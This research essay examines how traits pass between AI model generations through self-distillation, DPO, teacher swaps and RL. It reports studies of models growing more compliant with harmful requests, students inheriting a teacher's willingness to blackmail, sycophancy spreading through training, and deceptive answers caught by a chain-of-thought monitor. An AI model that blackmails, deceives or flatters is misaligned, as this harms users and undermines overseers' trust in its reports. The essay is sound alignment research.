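This explains why the drift continues, but not why it leads to harmful answers. When the researchers showed the harmless cues to the untrained models, compliance stayed the same or fell, so testing the cue on the first model would not have predicted the outcome. They tentatively suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words, where a refusal normally begins, and that repetition amplifies this change. The trained models did differ most from the initial one in those first words.

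Self-distillation can also weaken good traits. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that self-distillation can make a model express less uncertainty as it reasons, which may lead to more answers that are both wrong and confident.

### Reconciling the two results

The table compares the main procedures in the two studies.

| Procedure | Each round starts from | Training pushes the model | Result |
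|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, restarted | Initial model | Towards its predecessor's answers | Traits mostly hold or decay |
| Document fine-tuning, continued | Latest model | Towards its own documents | No amplification |
| DPO, restarted | Initial model | Towards its predecessor's answers and away from the initial model's | Almost no amplification |
| DPO, continued | Latest model | Towards its predecessor's answers and away from the initial model's | Reliable amplification of some traits |
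| Self-distillation, frozen teacher | Latest model | Towards the initial model with a cue | No rise in compliance |
| Self-distillation, moving teacher | Latest model | Towards the latest model with a cue | Large rise in compliance |

DPO and self-distillation are the two procedures with large, repeatable effects. Both continue training from the latest weights, and both train toward a target that stays beyond the model's current behavior. The rejected answers maintain that gap in DPO, and the cue maintains it in self-distillation. When a procedure lacks either the continued training or the gap, drift is rare or soon stops. The exceptions are the fragile amplifications seen with very small datasets, where chance plays a large part.

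The studies also count rounds differently. A cycle in Roe and colleagues' experiments is a whole training run on a fixed dataset. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, each update uses one answer, and the teacher changes after every update. The Phi-4 model that reached 94% went through its 20 requests four times, so it had 80 teachers. Its compliance rose by less than one percentage point per update on average, but a developer who saw only the first and last models would record a single generation in which compliance more than tripled. A retention coefficient of 1.01 per update compounds to 2.2 over 80 updates. Any value of r therefore needs a unit, such as an update, a training run or a release.

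The two studies also measure different quantities. Roe and colleagues installed a trait and measured how much of it lasted, so their results are mainly evidence about r. Abdel Sadek and colleagues started from models that handled every training request safely, and harmful behaviour appeared anyway. In the recursion, error that arises without a flawed parent is fresh error, b. The latter experiments did not compare parents with different levels of misalignment, so they do not determine r. Both results can be true, because a procedure might retain little of its parents' faults and still create new ones.

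Estimates of r and b depend on the training procedure and the trait as well as the model, so a developer who changes the procedure needs a new estimate. Under continued DPO, Qwen3-4B amplified bliss strongly but misalignment barely. It did not amplify bliss under restarted supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B became dangerous or stayed safe depending on the cue.

This also means developers can choose procedures that limit drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal et al., 2020) gives an early example. Dialogue agents trained only to complete a task tend to corrupt their language, such as by shortening "is it a cat?" to "is cat?". The researchers copied the agent at intervals, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate the copy's messages for a limited number of steps. The original learned regular patterns more easily than odd ones, so it improved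 at the task while its language drifted less. The agent kept its weights from round to round, so developers can limit drift without restarting from the initial model.

### Who selects the outputs

Models rarely train on a random sample of their outputs, because developers filter answers and users share the ones they like. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which someone picks one of several outputs, favouring those with a higher reward, and the next model learns from the picks. They proved that the average reward rises in every round, by at least an amount proportional to how much the rewards vary. The loop ends with a model that produces only the highest-rewarded outputs the first model could produce.

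Suppose that a share p of a model's answers are flattering. Users see two answers at a time, and when only one of them is flattering they choose it two times out of three. Both answers are flattering with probability p², and exactly one is with probability 2p(1 − p), so the next model's share is

p(n+1) = p² + (2/3)·2p(1 − p) = p + p(1 − p)/3

A mild preference for flattery during training can raise the share of flattering answers from 10% in one model to 13% in its successor, 73% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. The retention coefficient r is the difference between two successors divided by the difference between their parents. Parents at 10% and 12% have successors that differ by 2.5 percentage points, so r is about 1.26, but by the time parents are at 88% and 90%, their successors differ by only 1.5 points and r is about 0.74. The preference can thus amplify a rare trait at first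 and later make its frequency almost independent of where the lineage started.

Falahati and colleagues extend this theory to two selectors, the model's owner and the public. The owner first filters what the model learns from. The public then decides which of its outputs survive to enter later training data. The long-run result depends on how far the two agree about the best outputs:

- If they agree completely, only the outputs that both rate highest survive, and variety disappears at an exponential rate.
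- If they agree in part, only the outputs that both rate highest survive, and each side's other favourites vanish.
- If they agree on none, the owner's favourites survive, and the public only chooses among them.

In the third case, even if the public valued honesty above all, it could only pick the most honest of the outputs that the owner had already selected for some other quality.

The theory also predicts that the surviving outputs keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the first model. If neither selector prefers one of two surviving styles of answer to the other, and the first model used one twice as often, every later model does too. In the recursion, differences that don't affect selection have r = 1, while differences that do affect it eventually disappear. An accidental quirk of an early model could therefore outlast a trait that its developers worked hard to install,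 if the quirk has no effect on selection and the trait makes outputs less likely to be selected.

Falahati and colleagues prove that, when the two selectors disagree, no loop of this kind can simultaneously preserve both sides' favourites, give both equal influence and reach an outcome that doesn't depend on its starting point. They tested the theory by training GPT-2, a small early language model, on sentences that two simulated selectors chose by length. When both selectors favoured four-word sentences, the model converged on that length within ten rounds. When they favoured different lengths, it again settled at around four words. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so it is hard to tell whether the owner's preference prevailed. The theory assumes fixed preferences and models that perfectly reproduce their training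 data.

Selectors may also be malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that user satisfaction still rises if the rewards used for selection correlate positively with what users want. If an attacker makes that correlation negative, repeated training can move the model away from users' preferences.

### When nobody selects

Without selection, a chain of learners tends to drift towards whatever they find easiest to learn. In 2007, the cognitive scientists Griffiths and Kalish proved a version of this for chains in which each learner uses Bayesian inference on data from the previous one. These chains converge to the learners' prior, the expectations they had before seeing any data. In restarted self-training, the base model's tendencies play a role similar to the prior's.

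*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested this idea with ten generations of restarted training in two 7-billion-parameter models. One measure was systematicity, which is high when sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. The chains started from either ordinary text or artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The table gives the averages for one of the models, LLaMA-2.

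| Generation | Ordinary starting text | Regular starting text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Systematicity first rose and then fell, so its step ratio went from above 1 to below 1. The difference between the chains shrank much more evenly, which implies a retention coefficient r of about 0.86 per generation up to the third and 0.84 after that. These estimates are rough, because the last difference is small and the starting texts differed in more than one way. But they suggest that r can stay almost constant while b changes. If both were constant, with r between 0 and 1, systematicity could only move steadily towards a fixed point, so it could not rise and then fall.

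Rare sentence constructions lost the most diversity. After ten generations, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, were among the first to disappear. If alignment traits behave the same way, a rule that matters only in unusual situations would fade sooner than everyday politeness.

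Filtering helped only when it selected text for quality. When Guo and colleagues kept a random 70% of the text in each generation, systematicity still fell to 0.33. When they kept the 70% that a larger model scored highest on tests of whether the text conveyed its content, systematicity ended at 0.48, above its starting level.

### Mixing in human data

Researchers first studied these training loops as a threat to quality. In model collapse, models trained on earlier models' outputs lose rare content first and then degrade more generally. The early experiments by Shumailov and colleagues ran for five to ten generations with no outside data. By 2024, several groups had shown that adding human data in each round could stabilise the loop. Ferbach and colleagues proved that adding human data also limits the drift that selection causes.

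Even when human data limits drift, a model can still drift far. If 10% of the human-written answers in the flattery example are flattering, a model that gets half of each round's training data from people settles at 14% flattery. If only a tenth of the data comes from people, it settles at 71%. Human data also pulls a model towards what people wrote, which may differ from what its developers intend. In this example, no amount of human data would bring flattery below 10%.

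Later papers disagree about how much human data is needed to prevent collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that, for models that estimate the mean and spread of a bell curve, any fixed share above zero is enough, and so is a share that shrinks slowly enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that more is needed than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that small fixed shares are not enough.

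Part of the disagreement may be about how long recovery takes. If a model only estimates an average, and a share q of its data comes from its predecessor, it inherits exactly q of the predecessor's error, so r = q. Removing 90% of an initial error then takes about 22 generations with 10% human data and about 230 with 1%. Both lineages eventually recover, but only the first does so soon enough to matter to a developer. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable* likewise finds that convergence slows as the share of human data approaches zero.

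Some error may remain however long a model trains on its own outputs. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that, in a simple prediction task, a fixed share of synthetic data leaves an error that a larger dataset cannot remove. This error grows with the square of that share, so doubling the share roughly quadruples it. Developers can prevent collapse by keeping all their old data and adding to it, but *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that this alone cannot make models better from one round to the next.

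These results concern how faithfully a model reproduces its data, and few of them measure a trait such as honesty. Their methods may still help estimate r and b. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) tested whether measurements of single generations could predict the risk that a generator would lose most of the typical examples of a rare category over six generations. For nine of ten small generators, the forecasts were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, the average error was 16.4 points, because its response to its training data changed from one generation to the next. Short trial chains of several generations revealed this problem, which single-generation measurements could not have done.

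## How can what the parent passes on be separated from what the developer adds?

A new model can resemble its predecessor without inheriting anything from it, because the same company usually trains both on much of the same pretraining text, reuses its prompts and graders (the people or models that score answers), and employs many of the same staff. In the recursion e(n+1) = r·e(n) + b, r represents inheritance and b represents what happens regardless of the parent. To separate r from b, researchers have to vary the parent and keep everything else the same.

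### The same problem in genetics

Geneticists studying traits such as height face the same difficulty. In parent–offspring regression, they plot each child's height against the average height of its parents and fit a line. The slope shows how much of the height difference between two sets of parents reappears, on average, between their children. If families differed only in their genes, the slope would equal the heritability of height, the share of its variation that comes from the additive effects of genes. But families also differ in food, income and medical care. Tall parents who ate well as children may feed their own children well, in which case the slope overstates heritability because it includes the effect of food.

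A similar plot of AI models can mislead badly. Suppose three companies' lineages have settled at errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and r is 0.5 in all of them. Each successor has the same error as its parent, so a line through the three points has a slope of 1. The slope would also be 1 if r were 0 or 0.9, because the companies' different values of b maintain the differences between their models' errors.

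Biologists can remove much of this confusion in animals by cross-fostering. They move eggs or newborns between nests, so that one pair supplies the genes and another raises the young. They later compare the offspring with both pairs. Resemblance to the genetic parents can't come from a shared nest, but it can come from what the offspring received before the move, such as nutrients in the egg.

The equivalent for AI is to swap the teacher and keep the student's base model, prompts and training procedure the same. AI researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can give identical copies of one student to different teachers. But they also face a version of the egg problem, because a base model may have absorbed earlier models' behavior from its pretraining text, and swapping the teacher later can't undo that.

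Even an unconfounded estimate of r applies only to the conditions of the experiment. In the self-training experiments, retention varied with the training procedure. Direct genetic effects are also specific to an environment, as Gusev points out in *A molecular genetics perspective on the heritability of human behavior*.

### Two chains with different starts

One step of a single chain cannot determine r or b, so the simplest experiment runs two chains that differ only in the first parent's error. Subtracting one chain's error from the other's cancels the fresh error b, and the remaining gap is multiplied by r at each generation. In the earlier example, parents at 0.1 and 0.5 had successors at 0.11 and 0.47, so r = 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. Either chain then gives b, which for the first is 0.11 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.02.

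The method fails if the developer treats the two chains differently. Suppose staff notice the parent at 0.5 and add safety training that brings its successor down from 0.47 to 0.37. The estimate of r falls to 0.26/0.40 = 0.65, although the parent passes on as much as before. The people running the training should therefore not know which parent is which.

If each of the four models answers 100 test questions, sampling error alone gives the estimate of 0.9 a 95% margin of about ±0.4. That is too wide to distinguish a lineage that halves the gap from one that widens it. With 10,000 questions per model, the margin falls to about ±0.04.

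Asking more questions doesn't remove the chance differences between training runs. If runs with identical settings vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, using one successor per parent adds a margin of error of about ±0.35. Reducing that margin to ±0.1 would take about twelve successors per parent.

Longer chains help because the effect of r accumulates. After ten generations, the two chains in the example would be at about 0.165 and 0.305. Dividing the final gap by the initial gap and taking the tenth root gives r, and with 100 questions per model the sampling margin falls to about ±0.08. This works only if r is the same at every step, but in the owl chain the first step removed far more of the trait than later steps did.

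The method also assumes that a parent passes on the same share of its error however large the error is. If the share varies, comparing parents with very different errors gives an average over the range between them. Using parents with similar errors narrows that range but makes the estimate noisier. With parent errors of 0.10 and 0.14, the sampling margin on the estimated share would be about ±0.3 even with 10,000 questions.

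### Why a threshold means that r is not constant

König and colleagues measured transfer ratios for refusals in a paired experiment of this kind, run for a single step. In Qwen2.5, the ratios rose steadily with the damage to the teacher, but in Llama-2 they rose only once the damage passed a threshold.

The control student is essential because fine-tuning itself seems to have made the models slightly less safe. Without it, the researchers would have counted this decline as inherited from the parent.

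When two parents are too similar, a single answer can determine the inheritance ratio. Under the weakest treatment, the treated Qwen2.5 teacher gave one more unsafe answer in 100 than the control teacher, and the treated student gave one more than the control student. The formula therefore gives a ratio of 1.00, or complete inheritance, which König and colleagues treat as unreliable.

Their ratio always compares a treated teacher with the untreated one. Comparing treated teachers with each other, using the same data, shows more directly how r changes. The margins below reflect only the uncertainty from sampling questions.

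| Model | Unsafe answers, two teachers | Unsafe answers, their students | r | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1% and 45% | 2% and 5% | 0.07 | ±0.12 |
| Llama-2 | 45% and 94% | 5% and 25% | 0.41 | ±0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4% and 59% | 6% and 25% | 0.35 | ±0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59% and 92% | 25% and 60% | 1.06 | ±0.53 |

The value of r is not constant, even across teachers of the same model. In Llama-2, two gaps of similar size give 0.07 and 0.41. In Qwen2.5, almost two thirds of the earlier damage disappeared in one step, while the later damage seems to have passed on in full. Measuring r with slightly flawed teachers would therefore underestimate what a badly damaged model passes on, and using badly damaged teachers would overestimate it for a slightly flawed model.

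Part of this pattern comes from measuring in percentages. A teacher that already gives unsafe answers to 92% of requests cannot score much worse on the test, even if its internal state is still changing. Geneticists have a similar problem with diseases that are either present or absent. They often assume a continuous underlying liability, with the disease appearing once it passes some level.

Converting König and colleagues' percentages to such a scale, assuming the liability follows a bell curve, makes the Qwen2.5 ratio rise from 0.38 to 0.57 instead of from 0.32 to 0.61. The Llama-2 ratio still goes from below zero to 0.38. The choice of scale explains some of the variation in Qwen2.5 but not the threshold in Llama-2.

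König and colleagues suggest that the student's own safety training competes with the signal in the teacher's answers, and that Llama-2's training resists it for longer. They argue that a lack of signal can't explain the threshold, because Qwen2.5 students changed at the same weak settings. But the same settings did not damage the two teachers equally, which weakens this argument. At the second-weakest setting, 23% of the Qwen2.5 teacher's answers were unsafe, compared with 14% of the Llama-2 teacher's.

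The experiment also has only one student per setting, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the changes in r. König and colleagues note that it lacks another control, in which the teacher's activations are shifted by the same amount in a random direction. If a random shift also made students less safe, some of the apparent inheritance would be a general effect of learning from a teacher with shifted activations.

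### Swapping the teacher

Cross-fostering is closest to what Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team did with Gemini. The team wanted to know why removing bad examples from fine-tuning data so often fails to remove the behaviour. It studied three traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning and that other models lacked:

- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. A grading model rated the intensity from 0 to 10.
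- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test asked it to summarise documents from that year, using 800 prompts.
- Blackmail: the model takes an opportunity to blackmail someone in a highly contrived scenario.

In a separate comparison, Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the finished models. The scores were very similar on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers and cheating at a coding task, and on 50,000 prompts from real users. Later stages such as reinforcement learning therefore seemed to add little to these traits. The result surprised the team, which warns that it may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

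For the swaps, the researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show the three traits. They used four sets of answers to these prompts. One was Olmo's original set, written by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The researchers then trained a copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set, so that only the teacher changed.

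Blackmail and date confusion depended on the teacher. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers and disappeared with Olmo's original answers. Students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score higher or lower in line with their teachers, so the result does not depend on something unusual about the Olmo answers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference.

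It is not yet clear whether the prompts themselves cause negative emotion. Gemini's usual prompts come with its answers, and the distress might be in answers that only those prompts provoke. The team has not yet tried giving Gemini's prompts to other teachers. If negative emotion persisted, the prompts would be the more likely cause, and if it disappeared, Gemini's answers would be. The base model also matters, because Olmo showed much less negative emotion than Gemini after training on the same data.

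The results also include a real case where the step ratio estimates r poorly. Teachers scored higher than their students on date confusion but lower on blackmail. A student may score higher than its teacher because its base model or the prompts also raise its blackmail score. Across several pairs that share a base model and prompts, the slope of a line fitted to students' scores against teachers' scores estimates r, and the intercept estimates the contribution of everything else. This is parent–offspring regression again, but with the environment held constant.

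The Google DeepMind team concludes that whether traits pass from teacher to student depends on the data. It also considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The student doesn't seem to acquire a single general "Gemini" character either, since the same swap affected the three traits differently.

### Dropping answers and replacing them

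The team then mixed answers from Olmo's set with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the team chose the prompts at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to require fewer Gemini answers. A student with two teachers may inherit one trait in proportion to each teacher's share of the data, and another mostly from whichever teacher has it.

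A small share of the prompts determined whether the student showed date confusion and blackmail. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date, and for 540, at least one involved roleplay. Gemini answers to the date prompts were enough to produce date confusion even when every other answer came from Olmo's set. When the date prompts had Olmo answers and the rest had Gemini answers, date confusion did not occur. The roleplay prompts had the same effect on blackmail. The researchers think Gemini blackmails in this scenario because it tends to roleplay, and that the student inherits this tendency.

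Yet dropping the same prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect. The student seems to pick up the behaviour from the teacher's remaining answers, which might contain milder versions of it or might suggest a kind of assistant that would behave that way. The researchers haven't identified which features of those answers are responsible. Replacing the answers to the prompts works better than dropping the prompts because it shows the student what to do instead.

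Filtering is therefore a misleading test of inheritance. In this experiment, date confusion and blackmail both came from the parent, but a developer who deleted every suspicious answer and found these traits unchanged might have concluded that they did not. In the recursion, deleting the most obvious examples may barely change r, while better examples add to u, the developer's own contribution.

Blackmail was also easier to pass on than date confusion. Almost every targeted change affected blackmail, including one that used Gemini's answers on only 89 safety-related prompts, less than 1% of the data. Only the date prompts affected date confusion more than their number would predict.

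### A replication with open models

An independent researcher repeated parts of this work with open models. Teachers answered 20,000 prompts drawn from the same Olmo data, and students trained on the answers. The students came from different model families than their teachers, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation.

The finding about dropping and replacing answers held up when Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in almost every test, taught Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that had already been through chat training. The student's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26% (21% to 31% across three training runs). Dropping the 844 roleplay prompts left the rate at 26%. Replacing the answers to those prompts with ones from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails, reduced the rate to 9%.

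The result was similar for a new trait, denying documented facts about politically sensitive events in China. Qwen3.5-9B denies these facts about 44% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B denied them about 1% of the time before it trained on Qwen's answers and about 35% afterwards, even though a filter had removed every answer about sensitive Chinese topics (only four of the 20,000). Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model reduced the rate to about 5%, while adding the same prompts with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%.

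r was about 0.2 for blackmail and 0.8 for the false denials, assuming that training on a teacher without the trait would not have changed the trait in these students. Both figures are rough because the experiments had no matching control student for either trait.

Retention also depended on the student model. Gemma 4's blackmail did not pass to Qwen3.5-9B-Base at all, although the teacher and prompts were the same as for Nemotron. The researcher could not fully explain the difference. Both students used tools inconsistently and engaged with the scenario. A value of r therefore describes a particular parent and successor, and a laboratory that changes its base model between releases can't assume that the old value still applies.

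The clearest disagreement with the Gemini experiments concerns negative emotion, which did follow the teacher in the replication. Students of Gemma 3 27B, a model chosen because it often expresses despair, showed more distress than students of a Llama model, even after filtering removed every answer with detectable negative emotion. Filtering twice as many answers lowered the average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on the ten-point scale. The results may disagree because a teacher with an extreme trait leaves a larger difference to detect. The base models and details of the tests also differed.

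The replication also tested whether the trait passes because the student infers that it is Gemma and then imitates what it has read about Gemma's behavior. The researcher removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. A student trained on the remaining answers no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as despondent. The researcher did not test date confusion, because none of the possible teachers showed it.

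### When one trait turns into another

The link between roleplay and blackmail suggests that any experiment that follows one trait at a time can miss some of what the parent passes on. Subliminal transfer can also produce a related trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used teachers that preferred particular colours, including red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion. In students of the crimson and vermilion teachers, the preference for red increased more than the preference for the teacher's own colour. A researcher who measured only the preference for crimson would have underestimated what the crimson teacher passed on.

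Training also weakened the preference for blue in all the students. Before training, blue accounted for 88.5% of the neutral model's probability over 30 colours. If we compared a student only with the untrained model, we could mistake this shared change for an effect of its particular teacher. Comparing students of different teachers would cancel most of the shared change.

To allow for such effects, e can be a list of errors, one for each trait, and r a table of coefficients R:

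e(n+1) = R·e(n) + b

Each entry in R is how much one of the parent's traits contributes to one of the successor's. Suppose that each unit of roleplay in the parent raises the successor's blackmail score by 0.3. Two parents never blackmail anyone, but one scores 0.5 higher on roleplay. Their successors' blackmail scores then differ by 0.15. A researcher who measured only blackmail would see two identical parents and attribute the difference to chance or to the developer.

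The paired method still works with k traits, but it needs more chains. Filling in the whole table takes at least k + 1 parents with suitably different mixtures of those traits, not counting repeats to reduce noise.

### Measuring pressure within a training run

Swapping teachers varies the parent, but what the developer adds has to be measured separately, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team, which also includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several training pipelines. They want to replace the mostly qualitative arguments about why misaligned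 traits spread with quantities that people can compare and test.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work out a related decomposition in detail. They show that training changes a trait according to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Give every possible answer a score s for the trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training update multiplies that answer's probability. The change in the trait's average level T is then

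ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when answers that show the trait become more likely, whatever the reason. The full equation has a second term for changes in the same answer's score between updates. That term is zero for traits that researchers judge from the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering. An update multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.2 on average and the probability of other answers by 0.95. The flattering share becomes 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, a rise of four percentage points. This can happen even if the reward doesn't score flattery, since flattering answers might be correct more often. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

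The equation was tested on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt included a hint from the user, which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Sycophancy was measured by how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. As in the paired chains, subtracting removes an irrelevant factor, here the model's ordinary arithmetic mistakes.

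After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The equation's predictions for each update added up to a total close to the directly measured change. Every run started from the same model, so differences between the runs came from the training rather than from a parent. The developer can therefore introduce substantial new error without rewarding it.

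The equation also shows why the parent's contribution and the developer's are hard to add up separately. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, with a share p of answers having it, the covariance becomes

ΔT = p(1 − p)·(ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ and ω₀ are the average factors for answers with and without the trait. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04. If the same training pressure acts on a model in which only 1% of answers are flattering, the rise is a quarter of a percentage point. The pressure is equal, but its effect is sixteen times greater on the model that began with more flattery.

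Two parents at 1% and 20% would therefore have successors at about 1.25% and 24%, which gives r = 1.2 for this update. The paired method correctly measures the growth in the gap, but that growth comes from the combination of what the models started with and what the training rewarded, not from either alone. Geneticists call the equivalent a gene–environment interaction. In the recursion, a change in the developer's training can therefore alter r as well as b.

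When p = 0, the formula gives no change. Soubki and colleagues found the same in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where training could not spread a trait that no answer displayed. A small inherited tendency can therefore matter more than its size suggests if later training favours it.

Such a decomposition requires the probabilities a model assigns to the same answers before and after an update. Developers have these, but outside auditors of closed models usually do not. The decomposition also covers only one training run at a time. To estimate how much of a difference between parents remains after that run, developers would have to repeat it starting from parents with different levels of the trait.

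## What do the histories of released models show?

The large laboratories' public releases are the most important AI lineages and the hardest to interpret. No laboratory has published an experiment in which it changed the parent of a major release and kept everything else the same. The step ratios from these histories therefore combine what a model inherits with what its developers add, remove or repair. The histories also show how quickly measured faults appear and disappear in practice, and in one case a developer traced an unwanted trait through several releases.

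### What a version number hides

A new version number can mean that the developer pretrained a new model from scratch, gave existing weights another round of post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that shape behaviour), or distilled a large model into a smaller one. Further post-training keeps the old weights and any tendencies stored in them, while a newly pretrained model can inherit tendencies only through earlier models' text, judgements, code and other work. Retention could differ greatly between these cases, but laboratories rarely publish which one applies or which models were used to train others.

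With each major release, OpenAI publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists public internet text, material from partner companies, and information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.2, but it does not list any earlier model as a source.

The same card shows that models sharing a version number can change in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 came as an Instant model and a Thinking model, which reasons at length before it answers. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations involving hate, the Instant model's error rate rose from 10.3% in GPT-5.1 to 19.8% in GPT-5.2, while the Thinking model's fell from 17.6% to 7.7%. The step ratio from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is therefore 1.9 for Instant and 0.44 for Thinking.

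Version numbers can also skip or repeat. There is no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mainly compares the model with GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with more parallel computation. In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna under their existing names, while the July versions remained in use in some products. Counting generations by version number would therefore count some models twice and miss others.

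### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

The best-documented trait in any series of releases is a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it back to at least GPT-5.1. After that model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common, or step ratios of 2.75 and 1.52. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions rose again.

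ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and which instructed the model to be playful, produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. OpenAI would have expected the mentions to be spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up an internet trend.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. This is the positive covariance in the Price equation, and it made the model more likely to mention goblins, although nobody had intended to reward that.

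The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. This would happen if training multiplied the probability of mentioning a goblin by a similar factor everywhere. A factor of 1.5, for example, would increase mentions by 50% with or without the prompt, but would add far more of them where they were already common. The habit could therefore spread to the whole model while still appearing specific to one personality.

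OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit further. Rewarded answers mention goblins more often, and some of those answers are then used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

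In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which had led its models to mention goblins. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when the Nerdy responses were left out.

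OpenAI hid the habit in Codex, its coding tool, by instructing the model never to mention goblins or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove it. The measured strength of the trait thus depends on the prompt, as it did in the owl chains.

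The case shows that an accidental trait can persist across releases and even grow, but it isn't enough to determine r. GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins had two possible sources. One was earlier training data with answers that mentioned goblins, which counts as inheritance if earlier models wrote those answers. The other was the faulty reward, which may still have been active when GPT-5.5 was trained and would count as fresh error. To separate them, OpenAI could have trained one copy with the old data and a corrected reward, and another with filtered data and the old reward. OpenAI fixed both sources together, so a later model that didn't mention goblins would not show which fix mattered more.

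About five months passed between OpenAI's first check for goblins and the release of GPT-5.5, which still had them. A laboratory may start training its next model before it understands the faults of the last one, in which case the correction arrives at least one generation late. If a fault grows by half with each release and the correction takes two releases to arrive, the fault is 2.25 times its original size by then. Goblins were unusually easy to trace because a text search can find them, but no keyword search can find a tendency to overstate results.

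### Deception from o3 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI has also published deception rates for four successive reasoning models. It measured these rates with a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. The monitor flags answers that misrepresent this reasoning or the model's actions, for example by inventing facts or lying about which tools the model ran. In a test on labelled conversations for the GPT-5 system card, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of its flags were correct.

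The table combines the rates from that card with those from the GPT-5.2 card. The last three rows come from tests in which the honest response was to admit that something was missing, broken or impossible.

| Deceptive responses | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |
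| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
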